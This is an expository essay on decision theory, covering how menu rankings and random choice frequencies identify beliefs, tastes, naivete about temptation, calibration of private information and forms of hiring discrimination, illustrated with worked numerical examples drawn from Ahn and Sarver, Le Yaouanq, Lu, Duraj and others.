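Fay books a table believing that she is equally likely to want steak or salad, and that she will value the dish she wants at 1.5 more than the other. She therefore ranks menus as both Dan and Clara do. Over many dinners, though, she wants steak three quarters of the time and salad otherwise, so she orders as Clara does. Fay has misjudged her own tastes, and an observer might hope to detect this by comparing her menu rankings with her orders.

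Both axioms hold for her. Any option that she thinks worth adding is best for one of her two anticipated tastes, and both tastes do occur, so she sometimes chooses it. Any option that she sometimes chooses, other than through a tie, is best for one of her two actual tastes, and she anticipated both, so she thinks it worth adding. The theorem then supplies a joint representation with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The rescaled gaps are

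(½ ÷ ¾) × 1.5 = 1 when she wants steak, and (½ ÷ ¼) × 1.5 = 3 when she wants salad.

An observer who uses the model will conclude that Fay anticipated her tastes correctly and has the same values as Clara. Both conclusions are false, even though they fit all her menu rankings and orders perfectly. Fay would lose an average of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 per dinner if steak were dropped, and 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 if salad were dropped. A manager who relied on the model would think that the two losses were equal.

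Fay's mistake goes undetected because both axioms concern only whether the agent ever chooses an option, not how often. Someone who gave herself a 1% chance of wanting steak and then wanted it 99% of the time would also satisfy them. An agent's mistakes can violate the axioms only if she gives no chance to a taste that occurs, or some chance to a taste that never does. Le Yaouanq (2015) explains in *Anticipating preference reversals* why such weak axioms are enough. A ranking of menus that reflects only a preference for flexibility doesn't identify the probabilities of the tastes, so no positive frequencies could contradict it.

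This limits what the uniqueness theorem establishes. Within the joint model, belief and utility are both identified, because every joint representation that fits the data gives them the same values (up to the common unit of utility). But the model uses a single μ for both the probabilities the agent expected and the actual ones. If we let the two differ, the orders still identify the actual probabilities, but the ranking again identifies only the product of the expected probabilities and the utilities. The joint model separates belief from utility by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs equal the true probabilities. The axioms test whether she foresaw the right tastes, but not whether she gave them the right probabilities.

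Ahn and Sarver compare their approach with Anscombe and Aumann's choice of a state-independent utility function. They write that they instead "privilege the normalization of first-stage beliefs" that agrees with the choice frequencies. They consider this normalization arguably more compelling because it is based on "a physical benchmark of observed choices", whereas state-independence is an artificial benchmark.

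The comparison has some force. Anyone can count Fay's orders, but no one can measure whether money would be worth the same to Mr Smith if his wife died. However, the count shows only how often Fay wanted steak, not how often she expected to want it. These data can't show whether the two are equal, just as Mr Smith's bets couldn't show whether state-independence held, so reasons to believe it have to come from elsewhere. A regular who has eaten at the same restaurant fifty times has had a chance to learn how often she wants steak, so rational expectations may be a fair approximation for her. Someone choosing a pension plan or medical treatment for the first time has had no such chance.

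An observer could also ask Fay to compare her tastes directly. Karni and Safra (2016), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, assume that people can compare options across their own moods, for example preferring Beethoven's Ninth in a good mood to Mozart's Requiem when depressed. The observer could ask Clara and Fay to suppose that a fair coin decides which dish they will want, and to choose between getting steak for sure and getting salad for sure. Fay would be indifferent, because each dish gives her an expected gain of ½ × 1.5. Clara would choose salad, which gives her ½ × 3, against ½ × 1 for steak. The answers would reveal the relative size of each woman's gaps, which the observer could combine with her ranking of menus to work out what she had expected. These preferences are hypothetical, because nobody can offer a diner a choice of moods, and Karni and Safra accept that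 people can express them only in words. They also presume that the beliefs they derive agree with the choice frequencies, so they too assume that mistakes like Fay's don't occur. Sadowski (2013) instead adds objective states to the menu model.

Even if the agent's expectations are correct, the beliefs that the joint model recovers are about her own future tastes, not about external events such as rain, floods or the outcome of an operation. Ann always values a given betting ticket the same way. An observer who treated the tickets as dishes on a menu would find that she has one taste with probability one, and would learn nothing about how likely she thinks rain is. The joint model addresses the belief-value confound only when the agent is uncertain about her own future tastes.

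### Tastes the agent did not foresee

Gus books as if he will always want salad. He thinks a restaurant with steak and salad is exactly as good as one with only salad, and better than one with only steak. But he orders steak a quarter of the time. The steak passes the test with small changes, so he isn't choosing it because of a tie. He violates Axiom 2 because he orders steak without thinking it worth adding to the menu. He still satisfies Axiom 1 because he orders salad, which he does think worth adding.

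Before theorists combined the two kinds of data, they had no clear way to test whether an agent had overlooked a possibility. Her choice of menus can't reveal the oversight, because she chooses without that possibility in mind. Ahn and Sarver compare her ranking of menus with a list of possibilities taken from her own later choices. Having the observer assume a correct list would defeat the purpose of subjective states, which were meant to avoid such lists.

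Ahn and Sarver prove that Axiom 1 alone is equivalent to a representation in which the anticipated tastes S are a subset of the actual tastes T. The agent foresees the tastes in S and completely overlooks the rest. Suppose a diner books as if she might want steak or salad, and then orders steak 60% of the time, salad 20% and fish 20%. The observer concludes that she overlooked her taste for fish. When she orders steak or salad, she orders steak three quarters of the time, so the representation assigns her a belief of 3/4 that she will want steak and 1/4 that she will want salad. The axiom doesn't test these proportions, so she could have misjudged them just as Fay did.

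The uniqueness result is as strong as before for the tastes in S, but for the overlooked tastes only the probabilities are identified. The observer knows that the diner wants fish 20% of the time, but can't tell how much getting it matters to her, because her taste for fish didn't affect her choice of menu. A restaurant therefore couldn't use these data to decide whether to keep fish on the menu for her sake.

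An agent may also suspect that she has overlooked something without knowing what. Ahn and Sarver leave this partial awareness aside, although they think it more realistic. They acknowledge that the agent may learn during the study. Once Gus has wanted steak, he knows that he can want it again, so his ranking of menus may change while the observer is still collecting his orders. Both axioms depend on whether a frequency is exactly zero, which no finite number of dinners can establish. A diner who has not ordered salad in fifty visits may never want it, or may want it once in every two hundred.

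In the opposite pattern, the actual tastes are a subset of the anticipated ones, which corresponds to Axiom 2 without Axiom 1. For example, a diner insists on restaurants that serve salad and then always orders steak. She may value freedom of choice for its own sake, as Ahn and Sarver suggest, or she may have wrongly expected to want salad. The two explanations predict the same data.

Gus's behaviour also has a rival explanation. Perhaps he thinks salad is better for him on every occasion, but sometimes gives in to a craving for steak that he was sure he would resist. He would then rank menus and order dishes exactly as he does now. Having steak on the menu benefits him if his taste for it reflects a change in what is good for him, even one he didn't foresee, but leaves him worse off if the taste is a craving. Under the unforeseen-contingencies representation, every actual taste is a standard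 of what is good for the agent, so an observer who uses it assumes that Gus is not giving in to a craving.

### Temptation

Temptation affects how people rank menus when they anticipate it. Hana wants to eat salad but knows that she will sometimes order cake if she can, so she prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves both. Her preference violates the assumption that adding options never makes a menu worse. Ahn and Sarver maintain this assumption throughout, and it explicitly excludes temptation and regret. Her behavior also violates Axiom 2, because she sometimes chooses cake without a tie, yet adding cake makes the menu worse.

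Successful resistance causes a different problem. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who would choose salad over cake but still prefers a restaurant without dessert, because resisting cake takes effort. In the model of self-control that they use, which Gul and Pesendorfer introduced in 2001, the value of a menu is

max{u(p) + v(p) : p in A} − max{v(q) : q in A},

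where u is how good an option is by the agent's own long-term standard and v is how tempting it is. Suppose salad has u = 3 and v = 0, and cake has u = 0 and v = 2. The agent picks salad from the menu with both, since 3 is more than 2, but the menu is worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to her. A menu with only salad is worth 3. She makes the same choice from both menus and isn't indifferent between them, so consequentialism fails.

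Le Yaouanq combines a ranking of menus with choice frequencies for people who yield to temptation without any cost of resisting. The agent has one long-term utility function u that never changes. At the table, a possibly different utility function w determines what she picks, and she doesn't know in advance which w it will be. She values a menu by

V(A) = Σ_w μ(w) · u(the option in A that is best according to w),

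with ties under w resolved in favour of u. The distribution μ contains her expectations about her own behaviour. Her actual choices follow a random expected utility model with a distribution ν, which the observer recovers from the frequencies. She is sophisticated if μ = ν. She is naive if she systematically expects her choices to agree with u more than they do.

In this setting, an observer can measure what the agent expects to choose without using her later choices. Let α be the probability with which Hana expects to pick salad from a menu of salad and cake. The menu is then worth αu(salad) + (1 − α)u(cake) to her. Suppose the observer also offers her a lottery that commits her to salad with probability κ and cake otherwise, whatever she feels like on the night. The lottery is worth κu(salad) + (1 − κ)u(cake). She is indifferent between the two exactly when κ = α, however much better she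 thinks salad is. If the observer varies κ and finds that she switches at 0.7, she expects to pick salad with probability 0.7.

Suppose she picks salad half the time. A lottery with κ = 0.6 would give her salad more often than her own choices do, but she turns it down because she expects to pick salad more than 60% of the time. Le Yaouanq turns this into two axioms. Under No Commitment to Inferior Lotteries, the agent rejects any lottery that would deliver the better option less often than she picks it herself. Under Commitment to Superior Lotteries, she accepts any lottery that would deliver it more often. Sophisticated agents satisfy both axioms, while naive agents satisfy only the first. With larger menus, the axioms compare a group of equally good options with one that is better or worse. Pairs of options are enough if everything that tempts the agent does so for the same reason.

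Unlike Ahn and Sarver's axioms, these depend on how often the agent chooses an option. Le Yaouanq notes that conditions like Ahn and Sarver's are still necessary for sophistication here, but no longer sufficient. An observer can therefore detect that Hana expects 70% and achieves 50%, but could not detect a similar mistake from Fay's data. The difference comes from assuming a constant u. Hana's tastes at the table affect what she picks but not what it is worth to her, so a state-dependent utility cannot explain away the error. The test is only as reliable as the assumption of a constant u, which is a form of state-independence.

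Without it, a test of sophistication would wrongly classify Clara as naive. *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete* (Sarver 2024), lecture slides on joint work with Ahn, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, defines an agent as sophisticated if she is indifferent between each menu and a lottery that reproduces her own choice frequencies from it. Clara isn't indifferent, even though her expectations are perfectly accurate. The menu of steak and salad is worth 1.5 to her, but a lottery that gives her steak 75% of the time and salad 25% is worth only 0.75, because it often gives her the dish she doesn't want.

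Real decisions often mix the two motives. Le Yaouanq considers a gym member who should exercise on normal days but sometimes lacks the willpower, and who should stay at home when ill. Suppose that 80% of days are normal and that on those days exercising is better than staying at home by 1, but he goes only half the time. On the other 20% he is ill, staying at home is better by 1, and he stays at home. He knows all this. Overall, he goes on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of days. If we set the worse option on each day at zero, always going is worth 0.8 to him, never going is worth 0.2, and keeping the choice is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. He prefers committing to the gym to keeping the choice, so he looks like someone with a simple temptation problem. A lottery that sends him to the gym with probability κ and otherwise keeps him at home is worth 0.2 + 0.6κ, which equals the value of keeping the choice when κ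 = 2/3. The observer would infer that he expects to go two thirds of the time and call him naive, even though he correctly expects to go 40% of the time.

Le Yaouanq concedes that the menu ranking and the choice frequencies can't reveal this error. If the experimenter can see when the member is ill, they can run the test separately for sick days and normal days. Otherwise they have to use information other than the choice data to judge whether the member has one constant standard.

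Self-control costs also make a low threshold ambiguous. If Hana expects that resisting cake will be unpleasant, the menu with cake is worth less to her, and she will accept commitments with a lower κ. A threshold below her actual frequency of choosing salad could therefore mean that she is too pessimistic about herself or that she dislikes the effort. Self-control costs can't explain a threshold above that frequency, because they lower the threshold. Le Yaouanq proves that choices that count as naive in a model without self-control costs still count as naive when the model includes them. Ahn and colleagues argue that no definition of naivete can satisfactorily handle both self-control and random choice, and restrict their own to agents whose choices from each menu are not random.

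To avoid the problem of changing standards, Le Yaouanq tested the method on forgetfulness. On each of ten days, participants earned a money prize if they logged in to a website and nothing if they forgot. It is reasonable to assume that everyone always preferred the prize. Before the ten days began, Le Yaouanq found the κ at which each participant was indifferent between this arrangement and one that paid the prize with probability κ whether or not they logged in. He then compared κ with how often they logged in. By this measure, 56% of the participants were naive, 29% were sophisticated and 15% were pessimistic. Memory lapses are not changes of taste, and ten days give only a rough estimate of each participant's frequency. Still, most participants misjudged how often they would log in, contrary to rational expectations.

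## Choice that varies because private information varies

Clara's orders varied because her tastes did, but choices can also vary because the agent learns something different each time. Every morning, Iris looks at the sky and decides whether to bet on rain. She always wants the same prizes, but what she sees changes her opinion of the weather, so she accepts the bet on some mornings and refuses it on others. An observer who doesn't know what she sees can record only how often she accepts.

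*Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu 2015) models agents like Iris. The agent receives a private signal, forms a posterior belief about an objective state, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. The observer records how often she picks each act from each menu. Lu assumes that her utility function is the same after every signal and in every state, and that the quality of her information doesn't depend on the menu. The frequencies can also come from a population, such as buyers of health insurance who each know something about their own health.

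### How sure payoffs reveal beliefs

Give the best available prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. A sure payoff of a is a lottery that yields the best prize with probability a and the worst prize otherwise, whatever the weather. It is worth a to Iris, however cautious she is about money. A bet on rain yields the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, so it is worth q, her posterior probability of rain. She takes the bet over the sure payoff when q is at least a. If μ is the distribution of her posteriors, then

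frequency of choosing the bet over a = μ(q ≥ a).

Suppose Iris thinks rain is 80% likely on half of all mornings and 20% likely on the other half. She always takes the bet when a is below 0.2, takes it half the time when a is between 0.2 and 0.8, and never takes it when a is above 0.8. The frequency drops by 0.5 at both 0.2 and 0.8, so the observer learns both posteriors and how often each occurs.

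At exactly 0.2 or 0.8, Iris is indifferent on some mornings but not on others. Lu's model requires any two acts to tie either always or never, so strictly speaking her posteriors would need to be spread slightly around 0.2 and 0.8. The spread can be as small as we like, so we can ignore it in the calculations.

With three states, bets on one state at a time aren't enough to identify the distribution of an agent's posteriors. Suppose Jan's posteriors for rain, snow and dry weather are equally likely to be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) or (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and Kim's are equally likely to be (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) or (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Both give each kind of weather a probability of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 equally often, so they accept bets on a single state equally often. A ticket worth 1 in rain, 0.5 in snow and nothing in dry weather distinguishes them. Jan values it at 0.75, 0.35 or 0.4,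 and Kim values it at 0.65, 0.25 or 0.6. If the alternative is a sure payoff of 0.7, Jan takes the ticket a third of the time and Kim never does.

Lu proves that choices between two acts at a time always identify the whole distribution of posteriors. Comparing an act with every sure payoff gives the distribution of the act's expected utility, which is a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities. The available acts cover every set of weights, up to scale, and the distributions of all these sums together determine the joint distribution of the probabilities.

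The observer can test some of the assumptions. In the *Supplement to “Random Choice and Private Information”* (2016), Lu adds to Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms the condition that choices among sure payoffs never vary, since information about the weather doesn't affect those payoffs. If Iris sometimes takes a sure 0.4 over a sure 0.5, her choices vary for some other reason. The model also fails if she studies the sky harder when more is at stake, because the distribution of her posteriors would then depend on the menu.

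### The value of a menu of bets

Now offer Iris a menu with a bet on rain and a bet against it. One of the two bets is worth 0.8 to her after either signal, so the menu is worth 0.8 before she looks at the sky. An observer can work this out without first finding her posteriors. The observer adds a sure payoff of a to the menu and records how often she still picks one of the bets. For any menu F, Lu shows that

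V(F) = ∫₀¹ (frequency of choosing from F when a is also available) da.

The formula holds because the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over a from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity is at least a. With the two bets, the frequency is 1 until a reaches 0.8 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.8. With only the bet on rain, the frequency is 1 until a reaches 0.2, one half from there to 0.8, and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Choosing her bet after looking at the sky is therefore worth 0.3 more to Iris than committing to a bet on rain.

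We can also derive choice frequencies from the values of menus. A menu with the bet on rain and a sure payoff a between 0.2 and 0.8 is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × a. If a rises by 0.01, the menu's value rises by 0.005, because Iris takes the sure payoff half the time. That frequency is the slope of the menu's value with respect to a. Lu compares this result to Hotelling's lemma, by which a firm's output equals the rate at which its profit rises with the price.

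Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014), in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, study the same kind of agent before the signal arrives. Their data are a ranking of menus of acts, and they value a menu by

V(F) = ∫ max{Σₛ q(s)f(s) : f in F} dp(q),

where p is the distribution of posteriors that the agent expects and f(s) is the utility of act f in state s. They prove that the ranking identifies p. Clara's ranking of menus fixed only the product of each taste's probability and its strength. If we similarly doubled the weights on rain and dry weather after one signal and halved that signal's probability, Iris's ranking of menus wouldn't change. However, the doubled weights would sum to two, so they would no longer be a posterior. Dillenberger and colleagues can exclude such rescalings because they measure payoffs in units of utility that have the same value after every signal and in every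 state.

Most of their axioms are the familiar ones for ranking menus. The main new axiom is that adding an act never improves a menu that already has an act at least as good in every state. This would be unreasonable for someone like Clara, who might come to want a different prize.

The ranking also reveals whether the agent expects to learn definite facts or only clues. Dillenberger and colleagues give an example that fits someone who expects her posterior probability of rain to be 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. She values a choice between a bet on rain and a sure payoff of 0.5 at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the true weather determined what she would learn, she could commit in advance to one option in rain and one in dry weather without losing anything, so one of these commitments would be worth 0.7. But committing to the bet in rain and the sure payoff in dry weather is worth 0.75, and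 the other commitments are worth 0.5 or less. She must therefore expect a fallible clue.

A regulator could use such rankings to look for insider trading. Suppose a company offers an employee either shares that he can't sell until after an announcement or shares that he can also sell at the market price beforehand. If he expects no news before the announcement, he should be indifferent between them. If he would pay for the option to sell early, he may expect private information. Dillenberger and colleagues point out that unscheduled public news could also make this option valuable, so the regulator would have to check whether the employee values it more than the market does.

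### When the menu is worth too much in advance

Suppose that before looking at the sky, Iris is indifferent between the menu of two bets and a sure payoff of 0.9, but her later choices imply that the menu is worth only 0.8. She may expect better information than she receives, such as information that would give her posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1. But she would also value the menu at 0.9 if she were already 90% sure of rain and expected to learn nothing. The observer can distinguish these explanations by asking what the bet on rain alone is worth to her in advance. If she answers 0.5, her expected posteriors average 0.5, and the other 0.4 of the menu's value must come from information she expects to receive.

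The observer can't explain the gap by changing Iris's utilities, because they are the same before and after the signal, so a sure payoff of 0.9 is worth 0.9 at both times. In this example, letting utilities vary with the signal wouldn't help either. Whatever she sees in the sky, her best bet is as good as a sure payoff of 0.8, so she would have valued the menu at 0.8 if she had foreseen her own beliefs.

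The assumption of fixed utilities matters more if Iris correctly foresees her two posteriors but misjudges how often each will occur. Suppose she expects the promising sky on 70% of mornings. In advance, she values the bet on rain at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, but her later choices imply a value of 0.5. If utilities could vary with the signal, all prizes could be worth 1.4 times as much to her on promising mornings and 0.6 times as much on the others. The bet would then be worth 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.62 to her even if her expectations were accurate, and sure payoffs would keep their average value. A rescaling like this kept Fay's mistake about her tastes from being detected, but Lu's assumption rules it out.

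Lu's supplement gives a similar example to show that Ahn and Sarver's consequentialism is too weak a test here. An agent expects her posterior q to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but her actual posteriors cluster around one half, with density 6q(1 − q). Every posterior is possible under both distributions, so an act that she never chooses would also add no value under her expectations. She is therefore indifferent between menus from which she makes the same choices, as consequentialism requires. Yet she values the menu of two bets at 0.75 in advance, while her later choices imply a value of about 0.69.

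Lu proposes a stronger condition, which requires the agent to be indifferent between any two menus with the same average value according to her later choices. If her ranking of menus and her later choices each fit their own model, this condition holds exactly when she expects the same distribution of posteriors as she later forms and has the same utilities at both times.

An agent can also overestimate her information for one menu and underestimate it for another. Suppose someone expects to learn the weather for certain on one day in ten and to learn nothing on the other days. She actually gets a weak hint every day, which leaves her with a posterior of 0.4 or 0.6. In advance, she values a choice between the two bets at 0.55, below its later value of 0.6, but she values a choice between the bet on rain and a sure 0.7 at 0.715, above its later value of 0.7. Lu calls an agent prospectively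 overconfident only if the posteriors she expects are more spread out than her actual ones, around the same average, so that she never undervalues a menu. Iris fits this definition if she expects posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1.

Lu suggests, as an example of prospective overconfidence, a shopper who wants a wide variety of foods to choose from and then always picks the same one. This assumes that she wanted variety because she expected to learn something about the foods, but she may have just expected her tastes to vary. Prospective underconfidence is the reverse, and could result from confirmation bias. Someone who reads each new piece of evidence as support for her first impression will end up with more extreme beliefs than she expected.

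### Checking beliefs against the weather

We can't tell from the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 which of Iris's judgements is wrong. The sky may justify posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, in which case she was right about how much it would reveal but reacts too cautiously each morning. Lu accepts that choices alone can't settle this. The observer also needs to know what the weather was on each occasion.

The observer can test Iris's morning beliefs by offering her a choice each morning between a bet on rain and a sure payoff of 0.5. She takes the bet when she gives rain a probability of 0.8. If it rains on 80% of those mornings and 20% of the others, her morning beliefs are well calibrated and she overestimated her information in advance. If the figures are 90% and 10%, her advance valuation was right. If it rains half the time in both groups, the sky gives no information about rain, and both her morning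 beliefs and her advance valuation were wrong.

It rains on half of all days in each of these cases, so the observer can't distinguish them by counting rainy days. A test in Lu's supplement uses only such counts, comparing the overall frequency of rain with the average posterior, which the observer can calculate by integrating the frequencies for the bet on rain. Someone whose posteriors averaged 0.5 in a place where it rained on 30% of days would fail the test, but Iris would pass even if her hunches were pure noise.

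The full test uses the joint record of choices and states. Lu adds tickets whose payoffs vary only if one state occurs, and calculates the value of a menu from choices on the days when that state occurred. The agent is well calibrated if and only if this value matches the value calculated from all days, for every state and menu for which the calculation is defined.

An equivalent condition, which Lu takes from Caplin and Martin, is easier to picture. It considers all the occasions on which an agent chose a certain act from a menu, and requires that no other act on that menu would have done better on average in the states that occurred. Suppose it rains on 90% of promising mornings but Iris believes the probability is 80%. She is offered the two bets and a hedged ticket worth 0.9 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't. On promising mornings she values the ticket at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82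 and the bet on rain at 0.8, so she takes the ticket. On the other mornings she bets against rain. The ticket gives her an average of 0.86 on promising mornings, while the bet on rain would have given her 0.9.

### Identifying mistaken beliefs when tastes also vary

Lu's calibration test requires constant tastes. Duraj's *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) drops this requirement. His data give the probability that the agent chooses act f from menu A and that state s then occurs. The observer recovers the possible pairs of beliefs and tastes from the choices, and then compares those beliefs with the states that occur.

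The central axiom, correct interim beliefs, requires the frequencies of states after a given choice to be a weighted average of beliefs that the agent sometimes holds and that, together with her tastes at the time, make this choice optimal. If Iris takes the bet on rain over a sure 0.5, her belief in rain must be 0.8, so it should rain 80% of the times she makes this choice. If the alternative is a sure 0.1, she takes the bet whether her belief is 0.2 or 0.8, and any frequency of rain between 20% and 80% satisfies the condition. The axiom must therefore hold for every menu.

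If the axiom fails, the observer can identify both the beliefs the agent acts on and the true probabilities given her private information. Duraj makes no assumption about the source of the mistake, which could be wrong initial beliefs, misread signals or some other bias. He does assume that the agent updates consistently within her own view of the world and that no state she thought impossible ever occurs. In the version with many periods, the observer also records past choices and states, which show how the agent's beliefs and tastes change over time.

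Duraj illustrates the problem with an employer who sees an applicant's ethnicity or gender before deciding whether to hire. Applicants from both groups are equally likely to succeed. The employer may wrongly think that one group is more likely to succeed, or may simply prefer to employ people from that group. Either would make the employer hire its members more often, so hiring rates alone cannot separate the employer's beliefs from its values.

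The observer needs other menus to separate the two explanations. The observer could offer the employer a choice between a sure payoff and a prize that depends on the applicant's success. If the prize is worth the same whether or not the applicant succeeds, the choices reveal the employer's belief, and the outcomes show whether it is accurate. Duraj's data must include the state whatever the agent chooses. The state is easy to observe when it is the weather, but an observer often can't find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

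Duraj and Lu both assume state-independent utility, so an agent with correct beliefs can fail a calibration test if her utility depends on the state. Suppose Iris, like Bea, values prizes three times as much if it rains, and that her posteriors are 4/7 and 1/13. She chooses as if her posteriors were 0.8 and 0.2 and she valued prizes equally in both states. If her beliefs are correct, it rains on about 57% of the mornings when she takes the bet over a sure 0.5. An observer who expected 80% would wrongly conclude that she overestimates the chance of rain on those mornings.

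### Sets of beliefs

Iris may not have a single probability of rain. *Random ambiguity* (Lu 2021) extends the model to agents who have a set of probabilities after each signal and judge every act by its worst case. If Iris thinks the chance of rain lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, a bet on rain is worth 0.2 to her and a bet against it 0.4. With a single probability, the two values would sum to one. An observer who saw only her bets on rain and assumed she had a single probability would conclude that she thinks rain is 20% likely.

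Even with both bets, the observer may not learn the sets. Suppose Iris's range is 0.2 to 0.6 on half of all mornings and 0.4 to 0.8 on the other half, while Jan's is 0.2 to 0.8 on half and 0.4 to 0.6 on the other half. For each of them, the bet on rain is worth 0.2 or 0.4 equally often, and so is the bet against it. We can tell them apart with a coin toss that decides, before anyone knows the weather, which of the two bets they will hold. Lu assumes that such a toss doesn't protect the agent against her uncertainty about the weather, so the toss is worth the average of the two bets' values. That average is always 0.3 for Iris, but either 0.2 or 0.4 for Jan. If the alternative is a sure payoff of 0.35, Iris never takes the coin toss and Jan takes it half the time.

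Lu proves that choices between sure payoffs and lotteries over acts, like this coin toss, identify the entire distribution of sets. Without such lotteries, the observer needs choices from menus of more than two options. Lu also gives a condition under which the agent's choices before the signal are consistent with her later ones. Her initial set must contain every average we can form by taking one probability from each later set. For both Iris and Jan, the initial set runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

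## Values that depend on the state: changing the information, and other added data

Iris's morning choices revealed her beliefs because a prize was worth the same to her in any weather. In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) lets the value of a prize depend on the state and shows that choice frequencies under two information treatments identify both beliefs and utilities, provided that one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if the observer knows how often each signal occurs in each state.

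In *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), UC Irvine's announcement of an earlier talk, Lu assumes that the agent is Bayesian and that signals affect her beliefs but not her tastes.

### A hiring manager and a test

Leo decides whether to hire applicants from a minority group. He earns 100 dollars for each applicant he rejects. For each one he hires, he earns a bonus if the applicant turns out to be suitable and nothing otherwise. An observer varies the bonus and finds that, when Leo knows nothing about the individual applicants, he starts hiring once the bonus reaches 400 dollars. If a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not the applicant is suitable, he must believe each applicant has a 1/4 chance of being suitable, since 1/4 × 400 = 100.

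He may instead think that only half of the applicants are unsuitable, but value a dollar three times as much when the applicant is unsuitable. Rejecting an applicant is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 3 × 100 = 200 to him, and hiring one is worth 0.5 × 400 = 200.

Now the company introduces a test that shows perfectly who is suitable. Leo hires everyone who passes and rejects everyone who fails, and over many applicants he rejects half. His stakes no longer affect his choices, because after each result he is certain whether the applicant is suitable. His probability that an applicant is unsuitable is 1 after half of the tests and 0 after the other half. A Bayesian's posteriors average to the prior, so his prior was 1/2. Without the test, he acted as if the odds were 3 to 1 that an applicant was unsuitable, although he thought they were even. The stakes must therefore be three times as high for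 him when the applicant is unsuitable.

Without the test, Mia makes the same choices as Leo, but she rejects three quarters of the applicants once she has it. Her prior was 3/4, and her stakes are the same in both states.

The example satisfies Lu's conditions if both managers are Bayesian and the test doesn't change their stakes, because a perfect test is strictly more informative than no test.

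In *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* (UCLA Economics), Lu uses job tests to distinguish two forms of discrimination. In statistical discrimination, a manager with imperfect information hires fewer people from a group because of a stereotype about it, as Mia does. In taste-based discrimination, the manager hires fewer of them out of dislike for the group. Lu suggests similar comparisons for loan approvals before and after automated credit scoring, and for doctors who may recommend a drug because its manufacturer pays them. For the doctors, the change in information could be a better diagnostic technology.

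Leo's high stakes are only one form that a taste could take. In models of discrimination that follow Gary Becker, an employer will pay to avoid dealing with members of a group. Suppose another manager thinks that half of the applicants are suitable and dislikes hiring any of them as much as losing 100 dollars. Like Leo, he starts hiring at a bonus of 400 dollars, because 0.5 × 400 − 100 = 100, and rejects half of the applicants after the test. An observer who treats him like Leo will be right about his beliefs but wrong about his tastes. More menus would distinguish the two managers. If a rejection paid 200 dollars instead of 100, Leo would need a bonus of 800 dollars to hire someone, and the other manager would need 600.

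### Why only one scale fits

Most tests are imperfect, so the observer can't read the prior directly from the share of rejections. Suppose the test passes 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones, but the observer doesn't know this. After a pass, Leo thinks the odds that the applicant is unsuitable are 1 to 4. His stakes multiply these odds by three, so he acts as if they were 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7. After a failure, he thinks the odds are 4 to 1 and acts as if they were 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13. Each result occurs half the time.

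By varying the bonus, the observer can recover these "as if" probabilities and how often each occurs, in the same way that the observer used sure payoffs to recover Iris's posteriors. To find Leo's actual beliefs, the observer guesses how many times higher his stakes are when the applicant is unsuitable, and divides the "as if" odds that the applicant is unsuitable by that number.

| Assumed ratio of stakes | Implied belief without the test | Average implied belief with the test |
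|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The average belief must be the same with and without the test, because a Bayesian has the same prior in both cases. Only a ratio of 3 satisfies this.

To see why there can't be a second solution, suppose that the true ratio is c times the assumed one. When Leo's actual belief is q, the observer calculates

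cq / (cq + 1 − q).

If c is greater than 1, this is a concave function of q, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. More informative signals spread Leo's beliefs out around the same average, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average value. The observer's calculated average is therefore lower with the test than without it, as in the first two rows of the table. If c is less than 1, the function is convex and the average is higher with the test. The two averages agree only when c = 1. This argument uses Blackwell's standard definition of "more informative", but Lu needs only a weaker one.

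If the observer knows how accurate the test is, they don't need the treatment without the test. Mia, who thinks that three quarters of applicants are unsuitable and has equal stakes, also acts as if the probability that an applicant is unsuitable were 3/7 after a pass and 12/13 after a failure. Her data differ from Leo's only in how often applicants pass, which is 35% of the time for her and 50% for him. When 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable applicants pass, a 50% pass rate implies that half of the applicants are suitable, and a 35% pass rate implies that a quarter are.

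### Mistaken priors and biased updating

These calculations use the actual frequency of each test result, so they identify Leo's prior only if he was right about the applicants. Nora thinks that three quarters of them are unsuitable, when only half are. Her stakes are equal. Without the test, she makes the same choices as Leo. With a perfect test, she also rejects half of the applicants, so the observer will wrongly conclude that her beliefs are accurate and her stakes are unequal, mistaking her stereotype for a taste.

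Nora and Leo would still choose alike with a different test, as Ann and Bea did after seeing the clouds, because Nora's mistaken prior and Leo's stakes both triple the odds they act on after any result. To distinguish them, the observer has to assume rational expectations, as with Fay's orders, or tell both managers that half of the applicants are suitable. If they believed it, Nora would start hiring at a bonus of 200 dollars, while Leo would still need 400.

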